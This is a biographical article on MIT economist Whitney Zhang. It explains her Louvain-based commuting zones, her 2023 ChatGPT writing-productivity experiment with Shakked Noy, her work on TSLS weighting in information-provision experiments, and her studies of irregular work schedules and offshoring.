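# Whitney Zhang: an MIT economist's career and her research on generative AI and work

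## Education and first research, up to 2022

Whitney Zhang is a labor economist and PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She is best known for a 2023 experiment with Shakked Noy, a fellow doctoral student, that measured how ChatGPT changed the speed and quality of professional writing. More broadly, she studies what drives company decisions that affect workers, such as scheduling and offshoring, according to her profile at Equitable Growth, a Washington organization that funds economic research.

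Some terms come up throughout Zhang's career. Labor economics is the study of jobs, wages, hours and the decisions of workers and employers. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text or images in response to a written request. One way to find out how such software affects people's work is a randomized experiment. Researchers assign people by chance to a treatment group, which receives whatever is being tested, or a control group, which does not. Because the groups are chosen by chance, researchers can attribute later differences between them to the treatment. Economists often circulate their results as a working paper before a journal accepts them. A PhD candidate is a doctoral student who has passed the early requirements and is working on the dissertation.

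### Training and early jobs

Zhang took college-level courses while in high school, alongside veterans and mothers returning to finish their studies. In *Improving the workplace of the future*, MIT's 2025 profile of her, she says those classmates made her more curious about social and economic issues and the policies that affect them. She then majored in mathematical economics at MIT, intending to use mathematics to improve policy. She graduated in May 2021 with an S.B. (bachelor of science) and a minor in computer science, where she learned the coding skills she needs to work with data. She credits her exposure to engineering at MIT with drawing her toward questions about how technology and workers interact.

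Zhang's CV of March 2023 lists research assistantships with the MIT economists David Autor and Jon Gruber in 2019–2020. She spent the summer of 2020 as an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2022 she worked for Gruber again, and also for Heather Sarsons at the University of Chicago. The MIT profile also lists an internship at the World Bank and work for Nina Roussille, another MIT economist.

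Of these employers, Autor has had the most lasting influence on Zhang. She took his course 14.03, Microeconomics and Public Policy, which she says "cemented connections between theory and practice" and was "revelatory in showing the kinds of questions economics can answer." Autor later became her primary doctoral adviser.

In 2021, the year she graduated, Zhang was a finalist for the Rhodes scholarship to Oxford and won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, which supports students through research degrees. She stayed at MIT for her doctorate in economics. In 2022, she received three small grants from the George and Obie Shultz Fund. The first was for a project on what minority and non-minority workers believe about discrimination by employers, and the second was for a study with Andrew Komo of ways to encourage people to pay down credit card debt. The third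 was for a survey of how people search for jobs, which she planned with Noy, so the two were already working together before their ChatGPT study appeared.

### Redrawing the map of local labor markets

Zhang was the only author of her first journal article, "Improving Commuting Zones Using the Louvain Community Detection Algorithm", which appeared in *Economics Letters* in October 2022. It is about how to draw the boundaries of local labor markets in the United States, which economists must do before they can study those markets. If a factory closes and half of its workers lived across the county line, for example, figures for the factory's own county will give a misleading picture of what happened to wages nearby.

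Commuting zones are the usual answer. A commuting zone is a cluster of counties with strong commuting ties between them, meant to match the area in which people both live and work. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) developed the zones in the 1980s, because the metropolitan areas that other agencies had drawn did a poor job of capturing such ties in rural counties. USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* sets out how the method works. For each pair of counties, the researchers add up the commuters in both directions and divide by the smaller of the two workforces:

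$$\text{flow}_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB} + C_{BA}}{\min(W_A, W_B)}$$

Here $C_{AB}$ is the number of people who live in county A and work in county B, $C_{BA}$ is the number who commute the other way, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the numbers of workers living in A and B. The "distance" between two counties is 1 minus this flow. A computer joins the two closest counties into a cluster, then the next closest pair of counties or clusters, and so on. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs of counties with one from each cluster.

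This procedure would eventually merge the whole country into one zone, so researchers have to choose when to stop it. The USDA researchers stopped at an average distance of 0.98, meaning they kept joining clusters until the average tie between them had dropped to 2 percent of the smaller county's workforce. In its documentation, the USDA calls this threshold "seemingly arbitrary" and attributes the difficulty to the lack of a measurable definition of a labor market. A higher cutoff gives fewer, larger zones, so the choice of cutoff alone could change the results of a study of wages or unemployment.

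When Christopher Fowler, Danielle Rhubart and Leif Jensen of Pennsylvania State University updated the zones in 2016, they used 0.977, which they chose because it came closest to reproducing the USDA's zones for 1990. The original judgment therefore carried over into the new map. The 1990 zones also included corrections that experts had made by hand, without recording any rules for them.

Zhang replaced the clustering procedure with the Louvain algorithm, which needs no such cutoff. The algorithm takes its name from the Belgian university where Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, developed it as a fast way to find tightly connected groups in a network. Its yardstick is a number called modularity, which is high when most connections run inside groups and few run between them. For commuting, the calculation goes cluster by cluster.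 Take the share of all commuting that stays inside the cluster, subtract the square of the cluster's share of all commuting ties, and add up the results:

$$Q = \sum_{c} \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

In this formula, $m$ is the total number of commuters, $L_c$ is the number who travel between counties inside cluster $c$, and $d_c$ is the total number of ties of the counties in that cluster. Each commuter counts as two ties, one for the home county and one for the work county, so the ties total $2m$. The squared term is roughly the share of commuting that would fall inside the cluster by chance if every county kept its number of ties but those ties led to random places. Without this term, the best map would always be a single zone covering everything.

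In an invented example, counties A and B exchange 90 commuters, C and D exchange 90, and B and C exchange 20, for a total of 200 commuters and 400 ties. If A and B form one cluster and C and D form another, the AB cluster contains 90 of the 200 commuters, a share of 0.45. It has 200 of the 400 ties (90 for A and 110 for B), a share of 0.5, which is 0.25 when squared. The cluster therefore contributes 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. CD contributes the same, so the total is 0.40. A single cluster of all four counties would contain all the commuters and all the ties, so it would score 1 − 1 = 0.

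| Clusters | Share of commuting inside clusters | Sum of squared shares of ties | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D each alone | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| AB together, C and D alone | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| AB and CD | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| ABCD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The Louvain algorithm gets to the best of these maps in small steps. It starts with every county alone, then takes the counties one at a time and calculates how modularity would change if that county joined each of its neighbors. County A has only one neighbor, B, and joining it raises modularity by about 0.33, so A moves. B has nothing to gain by leaving A for C. If County C joined A and B, modularity would fall by 0.175, while joining D would raise it by about 0.33, so C joins D. The algorithm keeps going through the counties, often more than once, until no single move raises modularity.

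Next, the algorithm shrinks each cluster to a single point. Commuters between two clusters become a link between their points, and commuters within a cluster become a loop from its point back to itself. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on this smaller network. In the example, only AB and CD remain, with 20 commuters between them. Merging them would lower the score from 0.40 to 0, so the algorithm stops without anyone having to choose a threshold.

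This is a shortcut, because finding the map with the highest modularity is too hard to compute for large networks. The result can also depend on the order in which the algorithm goes through the counties, although Blondel and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the order made little difference to the modularity it reached. To check whether the groups were meaningful, they ran the algorithm on the calls of 2.6 million customers of a Belgian mobile phone company, using only who called whom. It found 36 groups of more than 10,000 people, and in all but one of them more than 85 percent of the members spoke the same language. In *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, written fifteen years after the original paper, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) counted the algorithm among the most popular methods of its kind.

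Dropping the cutoff still leaves a judgment about size, because modularity favors clusters of a certain scale. A test case in the 2008 paper has 30 groups of five points arranged in a ring. Every point is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The algorithm's first pass finds the 30 groups, but pairing neighboring groups gives a slightly higher modularity (0.888 against 0.876), so the second pass merges them into 15. A small rural labor market could be merged into its neighbor in the same way. A researcher can look at the clusters from the earlier pass, but choosing which pass to use is also a judgment about size.

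Davies and Maré (2020), in *Delineating Functional Labour Market Areas with Estimable Classification Stabilities*, had already extended the algorithm to commuting to map labor markets in New Zealand. Zhang's article applied it to US commuting zones and also examined how to measure the tie between two counties. She produced two sets of zones. "TS Louvain" keeps the USDA's measure, which uses the smaller workforce as the denominator, while "Sum Louvain" uses the plain number of commuters.

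The two measures can rank the same ties in opposite order. For example, a rural county with 1,000 workers might exchange 200 commuters with a city county of 100,000 workers, while the city county exchanges 2,000 commuters with another county of its own size. The rural tie is then ten times as strong as the tie between the two large counties by the USDA's measure (0.20 against 0.02), but only a tenth as strong by the plain count. The USDA's measure is therefore better for attaching small counties to the places where their residents work, while the plain count gives each commuter the same weight.

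Zhang reports that both sets of zones had a modularity 0.05 to 0.15 higher than the older zones. That is a sizable gain, since modularity cannot exceed 1, but it is her least surprising result, because the Louvain algorithm is designed to raise modularity and the older method is not. The share of people living and working in the same zone was also 0.01 to 0.02 higher under Sum Louvain, or one to two more people in every hundred. This measure is closer to the purpose of a commuting zone, but it tends to rise as zones get larger, so it is most useful for comparing maps with zones of similar size.

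She also tested the zones in a case study, where TS Louvain gave larger estimated effects and larger t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors). This is consistent with better-drawn zones, because poorly drawn boundaries mix workers from different markets and can obscure a real local effect. However, larger estimates are not necessarily more accurate, and one case study cannot show which map is right.

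Zhang put her zone definitions online for other researchers to use. The USDA has not switched to her approach. Its preliminary zones for 2020, released in August 2025, still use the older kind of clustering with the 0.977 cutoff. They also contain some strange results, such as a zone that joins San Diego County to three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. The agency said it would correct such cases in the final version.

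## The ChatGPT writing experiment with Shakked Noy, 2023

Shakked Noy came to MIT from New Zealand, where he had studied economics, mathematics and philosophy. According to his 2025 CV, he spent two years as a research assistant to the economists Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer before starting his doctorate in 2022. The job search survey that he and Zhang had planned in 2022 was still in progress in March 2023, when Zhang listed it on her CV alongside their new paper on ChatGPT.

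OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The two students, Noy and Zhang, collected their data from January 27 to February 21, 2023. On March 10 they circulated a working paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, with results for 444 participants. They published the study under the same title in the journal *Science* on July 14, with 453 participants.

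Noy brought two grants to the project, one from Emergent Ventures, a program of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and one from the Shultz Fund at MIT. A National Science Foundation fellowship supported Zhang.

### How the experiment worked

Earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, such as bookkeeping, that programmers could break down into explicit steps. It replaced little writing. Noy and Zhang wanted to know how much faster or better people would write with ChatGPT, and whether it would help weak or strong writers more. It could help weak writers more by making up for their lack of skill, or strong writers more if they had the skill to get the most out of it.

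In the manuscript of the *Science* article, Noy and Zhang report recruiting college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. The participants were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resource professionals and managers. Managers were the largest group, at about 42 percent. On average, participants had about ten years of experience in their occupation and earned about $70,000 a year.

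Each participant did two 20-to-30-minute writing tasks that resembled real work in their occupation. *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, MIT News's article on the experiment (Winn, 2023), mentions cover letters for grant applications, emails about a company reorganization, and plans for deciding which customers should get push notifications. Most participants said they had done similar tasks before.

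Between the two tasks, the treatment group signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and received some guidance on using it. They could choose whether to use it on the second task. The control group signed up for Overleaf, an online editor for technical documents, so that both groups had to register for a service. Fewer than 5 percent of the control group said they had used Overleaf for the task.

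Because everyone did the first task before the sign-up, Noy and Zhang could compare how much each group changed from one task to the next:

$$\text{effect} = (T_2 - T_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the treatment group's average times (or grades) on the first and second tasks, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the control group's. If the treatment group happened to contain faster writers, they would have been faster on the first task too, and the subtraction would remove that difference. The actual estimates also adjust for occupation, task order and how participants earned their bonuses.

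Experienced professionals in the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Three of them graded each text, and they often disagreed. The correlation between two graders' marks for the same text averaged only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A single grade is therefore a rough measure of quality, but averages over hundreds of texts are much more reliable.

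Participants received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their grades. One scheme paid $1 for each point, and another added $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, which gave participants a reason to keep polishing. ChatGPT saved about the same amount of time under both schemes, so the time savings do not seem to come from people settling for mediocre work.

### Faster work and higher grades

Access to ChatGPT cut the time people took on the second task by about 11 minutes, or 40 percent of the control group's average of 27 minutes. Quality rose by 18 percent. The plain averages differ slightly from these estimates because they leave out the comparison with the first task.

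| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on second task | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Average grade on second task (1–7) | 3.80 | 4.53 |
| Used ChatGPT at work in the past week, two weeks later | 18% | 34% |
| Used ChatGPT at work in the past week, two months later | 27% | 42% |

These figures measure the effect of being offered ChatGPT, which is smaller than the effect of using it. Only 80 percent of the treatment group used it on the second task, and an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the control group used it without being offered it. The offer therefore changed the behavior of about 60 to 70 percent of participants. If they accounted for all of the time saved, they saved about 16 to 18 minutes each on average (11 divided by 0.7 or 0.6).

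Uneven dropout is a possible weakness of the experiment. In the treatment group, 11 percent of participants left before the end, compared with 6 percent in the control group. If those who left were mostly people who struggled with ChatGPT, the results would overstate its benefits. Noy and Zhang recalculated the results under unfavorable assumptions about who had left, and the main findings held.

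The evidence that ChatGPT improves writing quality is weaker when time is fixed. Noy and Zhang had a fifth of the participants spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, to see whether ChatGPT would improve their writing even if it could not save them time. Grades rose by 0.33 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely grades vary), but the group was small enough that this could have been chance.

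Noy and Zhang also tested whether people wanted ChatGPT for quality as well as speed. After the second task, they showed some of the treatment group the text these participants had written without ChatGPT for the first task and let them revise it with ChatGPT. Although the text was already finished and ChatGPT could no longer save them time on it, 19 percent replaced it with ChatGPT's version and another 17 percent used ChatGPT to edit it.

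### What people did with ChatGPT

Most participants did little more than paste the task into ChatGPT and submit the answer. Noy and Zhang checked this by saving a copy of each participant's text every minute. After a large block of text appeared, presumably from ChatGPT, even the people who said they had edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average. Much of that editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. People who stayed active for longer did not get better grades, and the treatment group's texts scored no higher than unedited ChatGPT answers that Noy and Zhang had included among them.

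The two versions of the paper differ on how many people submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. In the March working paper, 68 percent of the treatment group reported doing so. In the later manuscript, the figure is 33 percent, and another 53 percent said they had edited the answer. The minute-by-minute copies show little editing, so the discrepancy matters less than it might seem.

In March, Noy and Zhang concluded from this evidence that ChatGPT mostly replaced workers' effort instead of adding to their skills, and warned that this could reduce demand for workers and benefit the owners of capital at workers' expense. In the later manuscript, they call the evidence ambiguous because ChatGPT needed little human help but also let people finish their work much sooner. The later reading is safer because the experiment did not include employers, who could use the 11 minutes saved to cut staff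 or to get more writing done.

Participants enjoyed the work more with ChatGPT, by about half a standard deviation. They also became more worried that AI would replace people in their occupation and more excited about what it could do for them. These changes in belief had disappeared two weeks later. Noy and Zhang attribute the changes to first impressions, since 68 percent of the treatment group had never used ChatGPT. They note that the control group's beliefs may also have caught up as the tool became famous.

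### A smaller gap between workers

People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points with ChatGPT and saved about 10 minutes. People with high grades saved about as much time but kept roughly the same grades, so the gap in grades between strong and weak writers shrank.

The manuscript measures this with a slope, which is how far apart two people's second grades are likely to be for each point between their first grades. In the control group the slope was 0.414. In the treatment group it was lower by 0.272, which makes it 0.142. For two workers who were two points apart on the first task, the expected gap on the second is:

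$$\text{without ChatGPT: } 2 \times 0.414 \approx 0.83 \qquad \text{with ChatGPT: } 2 \times 0.142 \approx 0.28$$

Even without ChatGPT, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.83, because grades depend partly on luck. A task may happen to suit the writer, or a text may happen to please the grader, and that luck does not carry over to the next task. With ChatGPT, the gap shrinks to 0.28, so ChatGPT accounts for only about half a point of the drop. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.8 points.

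The lack of editing probably explains much of this narrowing. Two people who submit nearly the same ChatGPT answer will get nearly the same grade, however well they write on their own. Grades that converge this way don't mean that weaker writers have learned to write better, and the experiment did not test whether anyone's own writing improved.

In the working paper, Noy and Zhang also looked for evidence that ChatGPT might open up new jobs to people who have good ideas but struggle to put them into words. They found no clear sign of this. People whose writing was weak compared with their other skills did not gain more than others and were not willing to pay more for the tool. On average, participants said they would pay about 0.5 percent of their monthly salary for a subscription, or roughly $29 a month on an annual salary of $70,000.

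### Use in real jobs, and the limits of the experiment

Noy and Zhang later asked the participants about their actual jobs. Two weeks after the experiment, the treatment group was about twice as likely as the control group to be using ChatGPT at work. After two months, use had grown in both groups and the gap was almost the same. Because Noy and Zhang had chosen at random who was introduced to ChatGPT, the gap suggests that many people would have been using it already if somebody had shown it to them.

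People found ChatGPT somewhat less useful in their jobs than in the experiment, rating it 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4. Among those who did not use it on the job, about a third said it was no help, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or their company's products. Another third had no account or had not heard of it, and the rest could not use it at work, often because their employers did not allow it.

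Those complaints match the main limits that Noy and Zhang acknowledge. Their tasks were short and called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing, which is what ChatGPT does best. Each task came with complete instructions, while real assignments are often vague. None required knowledge of a particular company, and the graders did not check facts. The 18 percent gain therefore reflects how good the texts seemed to experienced readers, and a well-written text with an invented figure could still have earned a high grade.

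Noy and Zhang made these choices for practical reasons. The tasks had to suit anonymous online workers, who had no shared employer to write about. Asking participants to look up one or two facts would have felt artificial, and checking every claim in a longer research task would have cost more than the researchers could afford.

Noy and Zhang also argue that the limits reduce the benefits but do not erase them. Checking facts takes time, but a writer who saves 11 minutes can use several of them for checking and still finish sooner. They note that newer versions of ChatGPT were already more accurate, and that users can supply the missing details about a company themselves. Their best evidence is that many participants kept using ChatGPT in their jobs, where they faced these problems. This shows that participants found it useful, but not how much time they saved or whether their work improved.

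The incentives also differed from those in ordinary work. Participants earned bonuses for good writing and gained nothing by taking longer. Office workers more often hope for a promotion, which can give them reasons to look busy or develop their own style, and ChatGPT helps less with both. Overall, Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in the real economy than in their experiment, and more need for human work alongside the software.

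### Wages, jobs and the wider economy

When the article came out in July 2023, Zhang told Winn that the effects on wages, employment, and the movement of jobs between industries depend on many things the paper has no evidence about, but she called the size of the gains "pretty revolutionary, at least for certain types of work." She also said that the right policies would depend on whether AI raises the wages of lower-paid workers or mainly raises the pay of people who already earn a lot.

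The manuscript gives some reasons why higher productivity need not mean higher wages. If programming becomes much cheaper, for example, companies may want so much more of it that they hire more programmers. Demand for advertising may grow less, so the same change could reduce the number of jobs there. Pay also depends on how much skill people need to work with the software. If only experts can check its code, they may earn more, but if people with basic training can do it, many more people can compete for the work and wages could fall.

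In MIT's 2025 profile, Zhang called the study "one of the earliest pieces of evidence" on how generative AI affects productivity, and said it had helped bring concrete data to the debate about work.

The experiment led Zhang to keep working on generative AI. She became a Work of the Future Fellow focusing on the technology, according to her undated profile at MIT's Industrial Performance Center. The profile lists her interests as the effects of AI on labor markets and on how companies organize themselves.

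The president's economic advisers also cited the study in *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 Economic Report of the President. In a footnote, they cite it together with a study of programmers as evidence from controlled settings that AI could bring sizable productivity gains. Equitable Growth says that the 2025 report also cited Zhang's work on generative AI.

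Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had commented on the paper, used its result in his 2024 forecast of how much AI will raise productivity over ten years. He needed a figure for how much AI saves on the tasks it takes over. He took the average of the 40 percent from the writing experiment and a 14 percent gain that Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had found among customer support agents, which comes to 27 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the rest of the calculation:

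$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20 percent of the economy and that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of those. After also accounting for labor's share of the value of this work, he estimated a gain of about 0.66 percent in total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

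If he had used the full 40 percent from the writing experiment, his forecast would have risen only to about 1 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed savings of 40 percent in their 2024 forecast and arrived at 6.8 percent. Most of the difference comes from their view that AI would affect far more of the economy (60 percent) and be profitable for half of the affected tasks. An experiment on writing cannot settle either point.

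In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) cite Noy and Zhang as evidence of gains on specific tasks, then examine AI's effects at 718 firms that develop software. AI agents, which can carry out long coding tasks with little supervision, increased code output by 30 percent. But the firms did not complete significantly more software projects, in part because people took longer to review the extra code.

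## Research on beliefs, work schedules and offshoring, late 2023 to 2026

After the ChatGPT experiment, Zhang worked on a paper about statistical methods and on two studies of how companies treat their workers. As of December 2026, only the methods paper appears to have public results.

Zhang wrote *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2024) with Vod Vilfort, also of MIT's economics department. The paper is about how to measure the effect of beliefs on behavior. For example, workers who think they could earn more elsewhere may be more likely to ask for a raise. This could be because of the belief, or because they are better at their jobs. The paper examines the experiments that economists use to separate the two explanations.

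### Experiments that change what people believe

In an information provision experiment, researchers ask participants about a belief, such as how much they think they could earn in another job. They then show a relevant fact to a randomly chosen group and nothing to the rest. Finally, they ask everyone about the belief again and record what participants do or plan to do.

Researchers usually analyze the results with two-stage least squares (the "TSLS" of the title). The first stage estimates how far the information moved people's beliefs. The second stage estimates how much actions changed as a result of that movement. Random assignment ensures that this movement is unrelated to how good people are at their jobs. In the simplest case, the two stages come down to one division:

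$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{average action, treatment} - \text{average action, control}}{\text{average belief, treatment} - \text{average belief, control}}$$

If the information increases the pay workers expect elsewhere by 2 percentage points on average, and their chance of asking for a raise by 1 point, the estimate is 0.5. This means each extra point of expected pay adds half a point to the chance of asking.

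This can be wrong for every worker. In the invented example below, Worker A underestimated pay elsewhere and Worker B overestimated it, so the same kind of information moves their beliefs in opposite directions.

| | Change in belief | Effect of each point of belief | Change in action | Weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | +5 | 1 | +5 | 1.25 |
| Worker B | −1 | 3 | −3 | −0.25 |
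| Average | +2 | 2 | +1 | |

The estimate is a weighted average of the two workers' effects, and each weight is the worker's change in belief divided by the total change of 4. Worker B's belief moved against the overall trend, so B's weight is negative:

$$1 \times 1.25 + 3 \times (-0.25) = 0.5$$

The result is lower than either worker's effect. If B's effect were 7 instead of 3, the estimate would be −0.5, and researchers would conclude that expecting higher pay makes workers less likely to ask for a raise, even though it makes both workers more likely to ask. Negative weights can also raise an estimate. If A's effect were 3 and B's were 1, the estimate would be 3.5, higher than both.

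### Which calculations are safe

Economists know that information moves people in different directions, and they have several ways of adjusting for it. Vilfort and Zhang show that the common versions all weight people by the same rule:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\Delta_i \times p_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j \times p_j}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far the information moves person $i$'s belief, and $p_i$ is the calculation's prediction of it. If the predictions are right overall, a person's weight is negative when their prediction has the wrong sign. The simple division above uses the same prediction for everyone, which is why it fails for Worker B. The other versions base their predictions on people's initial beliefs.

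| Version | Guess $p_i$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | +1 if the information is higher than the person's first belief, −1 if it is lower | Never negative |
| Gap | The information minus the first belief | Never negative, with extra weight on people who were far off |
| Line based on the gap | A straight line that predicts movement from the gap | Can be negative |
| Line based on the first belief | A straight line that predicts movement from the first belief | Can be negative |

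In the example, the direction version counts B's changes as +1 and +3 instead of −1 and −3. The weights become 0.83 and 0.17, and the estimate is 1.33. If both workers moved halfway toward the information, A's gap was 10 points and B's was −2. The gap version would then give A a weight of 0.96, for an estimate of 1.08. Both estimates lie between the two workers' true effects, but they differ from the plain average of 2 because A's belief moved more.

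The two line versions look more flexible, but a line that fits the group can be wrong about a particular person. Suppose three people's beliefs are 1 point too high, 4 points too low and 9 points too low. After seeing the information, the first person comes down by 1 point and the second goes up by 4, while the third doesn't believe it and stays put. The best-fitting line predicts that their beliefs will rise by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points. It has the first person moving the wrong way, so that person's weight is negative:

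$$\frac{-1 \times 0.5}{(-1 \times 0.5) + (4 \times 1) + (0 \times 1.5)} \approx -0.14$$

The direction and gap versions are safe only under certain conditions. The first is that people's beliefs move toward the information they receive. This is reasonable when researchers give people a growth forecast and ask what growth they expect. It is less reasonable when researchers tell people the unemployment rate and ask about inflation, because some people think high unemployment lowers inflation and others think it raises it.

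The second condition is that information matching a person's belief has the same effect on that belief as no information. Someone who expects 3 percent inflation and hears a forecast of 3 percent should still expect 3 percent. The condition can fail if people in the control group, who are given no information, look up the answer themselves. Vilfort and Zhang show that some outside searching does no harm as long as the experiment's information has a larger effect than the searching.

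The information must also affect actions only by changing the belief in question. If bad news about the economy makes people anxious and the anxiety makes them spend less, the calculation will wrongly count the drop in spending as an effect of their forecasts. Information that changes both what people expect and how sure they are causes a similar problem, because the calculation cannot separate the two effects.

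Some experiments avoid the problem of opposite movements by giving both groups information. Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart, for instance, showed some American households a pessimistic forecaster's estimate of the chance of a recession and others an optimistic forecaster's. Whatever a household believed at first, the higher number should leave it expecting a higher chance of recession than the lower number would. The difference between the two resulting beliefs therefore has the same sign for every household, and the standard calculation gives no negative weights. This works only if people find the two numbers equally credible, so Vilfort and Zhang suggest taking them from similar sources and presenting them in the same way.

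This design can also weight people more equally. Suppose everyone moves halfway toward whatever inflation forecast they see. If one group sees a forecast of 4 percent and the control group sees nothing, the forecast moves someone who expected 3 percent by half a point and someone who expected 14 percent by 5 points, so the second person counts ten times as much under the direction version. If the two groups instead see forecasts of 2 and 6 percent, each person's belief would be 2 points higher after seeing the higher forecast than after seeing the lower one, so both people count equally.

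The drawback is that the experiment then measures the effect of hearing one forecast instead of another, while a government deciding whether to run an information campaign would usually want to know the effect of hearing a forecast compared with hearing none.

### Two experiments reanalyzed

To find out whether the choice of calculation matters in practice, Vilfort and Zhang applied all four versions to data from two published experiments. In the first, Saten Kumar, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Olivier Coibion had told some firms that professional forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4 percent on average. They then compared what the firms did with what they had planned to do. Because every firm saw the same number, the two line versions give identical estimates. The safe versions gave much smaller ones:

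| Outcome | Direction version, as a share of the line estimate | Gap version, as a share of the line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of main product | About one half | About two thirds |
| Employment | 60% | 50% |
| Advertising budget | About one third | About one third |

For advertising, the line versions give a statistically significant estimate, but the confidence intervals of the safe versions include zero.

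Vilfort and Zhang take this as evidence that negative weights had inflated the line estimates. The two safe versions broadly agree with each other and differ from the line versions, which fits that explanation. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the differences for price and employment were only marginally significant (the lowest p-values were 0.078 and 0.081) and Vilfort and Zhang could not confirm that any of the weights were negative. They also used only one of the experiment's treatment groups and looked only at expected growth, not at how uncertain firms were, so their estimates do not directly correct the published ones.

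The second experiment was about workers' beliefs about pay elsewhere. Simon Jäger, Christopher Roth, Nina Roussille and Benjamin Schoefer had told some German workers the average wage of people of the same gender, age group, occupation, region and education. They then asked how likely the workers were to negotiate for a raise. The direction version's estimate was 30 to 40 percent larger than the other three, but the difference was not statistically significant.

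Negative weights are an unlikely cause here, because the gap version has none and still gives similar results to the line versions. Vilfort and Zhang suggest that the cause is the extra weight on people with large gaps. People who care most about pay elsewhere have probably looked it up already, so their beliefs are seldom far off. Those whose beliefs are far off may care least, and giving them more weight makes the effect look smaller.

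Vilfort and Zhang advise researchers not to use the two line versions. They favor the direction version for most purposes because it weights people by how much their beliefs move, as economists usually do in similar calculations. The gap version can be more useful to researchers mainly interested in people with very mistaken beliefs. The advice is easy to follow because it requires no new data.

Neither version gives everyone equal weight. Dylan Balla-Elliott, working independently on the same problem, set out to estimate the equally weighted average. His method requires stronger assumptions about how people learn and act. Vilfort and Zhang instead wanted to explain what existing studies had measured. The June 21, 2024 version of their paper was a working paper.

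### Why work schedules are unpredictable

Many low-wage workers have hours that change from week to week, often at short notice. Zhang and Nathan Lazarus, another MIT doctoral student, are studying why companies set schedules this way and how it affects workers. Zhang's November 2023 CV also lists Keith Chen on the project.

The Shift Project (2026), a research group at Harvard, cites studies that link unpredictable work hours to poor sleep, conflict between work and family life, and unstable household finances. Parents with such schedules also find it harder to arrange good childcare, and their children have more behavioral and emotional problems.

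Much of this evidence is correlational. In MIT's 2025 profile, Zhang notes that workers with inconsistent and inadequate schedules leave their jobs more often, which suggests that they dislike such schedules. But jobs with unpredictable hours often pay badly too, and low pay could explain some of this turnover and some of the other problems linked to these schedules. Researchers therefore need to compare workers whose jobs are otherwise similar.

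The main obstacle to studying irregular schedules has been data. Zhang points out in the profile that economists often have official records of what people earn but not of the hours they work. If two people each earn $15 an hour and work 80 hours over four weeks, a record of their total pay would show $1,200 for both, even if one worked 20 hours every week and the other worked 35, 5, 30 and 10. Previous research has therefore relied on surveys of workers.

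Zhang and Lazarus are using time and attendance records from a payroll services company. Zhang got access to the data through faculty connections. Such records cover many workers week by week and do not depend on memory. They could show, for example, whether hours vary more at some companies than at others that do similar work.

Exact records of hours worked do not show how much notice workers get. A person who works 20 hours every week may still learn only the night before which days they are. Nathan Lazarus studies notice as well as week-to-week changes in hours, according to his short biography from the Becker Friedman Institute. In *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability*, Farkas uses records from Homebase, a scheduling and payroll service, that cover hourly workers at small restaurants, bars and shops. The records include both scheduled and worked hours, so they show changes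 made after the schedule came out. Farkas uses them to study how unpredictability trades off against wages, since employers with worse schedules may have to pay more to attract workers.

Zhang's project on irregular work schedules received a $15,000 grant in 2025. According to Equitable Growth's *Determinants of Irregular Worker Schedules* (2025), the project aims to establish basic facts about schedules and to measure how predictive scheduling and minimum wage laws affect them. Predictive scheduling laws typically require employers to announce shifts in advance. Congress has not passed a national one, despite proposals such as the Schedules that Work Act.

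The project also aims to estimate whether regulation leaves workers better off, which it may not do even if it makes schedules more stable. A restaurant that must fix its shifts two weeks ahead might schedule fewer people, leaving its staff with steadier but shorter hours, a trade only some workers would accept. Zhang says in the MIT profile that she wants to consider such unintended consequences, and that it is important to understand why companies schedule work as they do. Stable schedules could be expensive if companies are responding to unpredictable customer numbers, but might cost little if the cause is poor planning.

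By September 2025 Zhang had results, which she presented at an academic roundtable to Starbucks employees who work on scheduling and staffing. The employees wanted to know more about how different practices affect workers and their productivity. She and Lazarus do not appear to have released a draft since then.

### Remote work and offshoring

In Zhang's other project, she and the MIT doctoral student Arjun Ramani study whether remote work makes it easier to move work to another country (offshoring). A company whose staff work from home has to put its documents online, hold meetings by video and judge people by what they produce. After that, hiring someone abroad may require few further changes. Time zones, language and employment law would still be obstacles, so the effect could be small.

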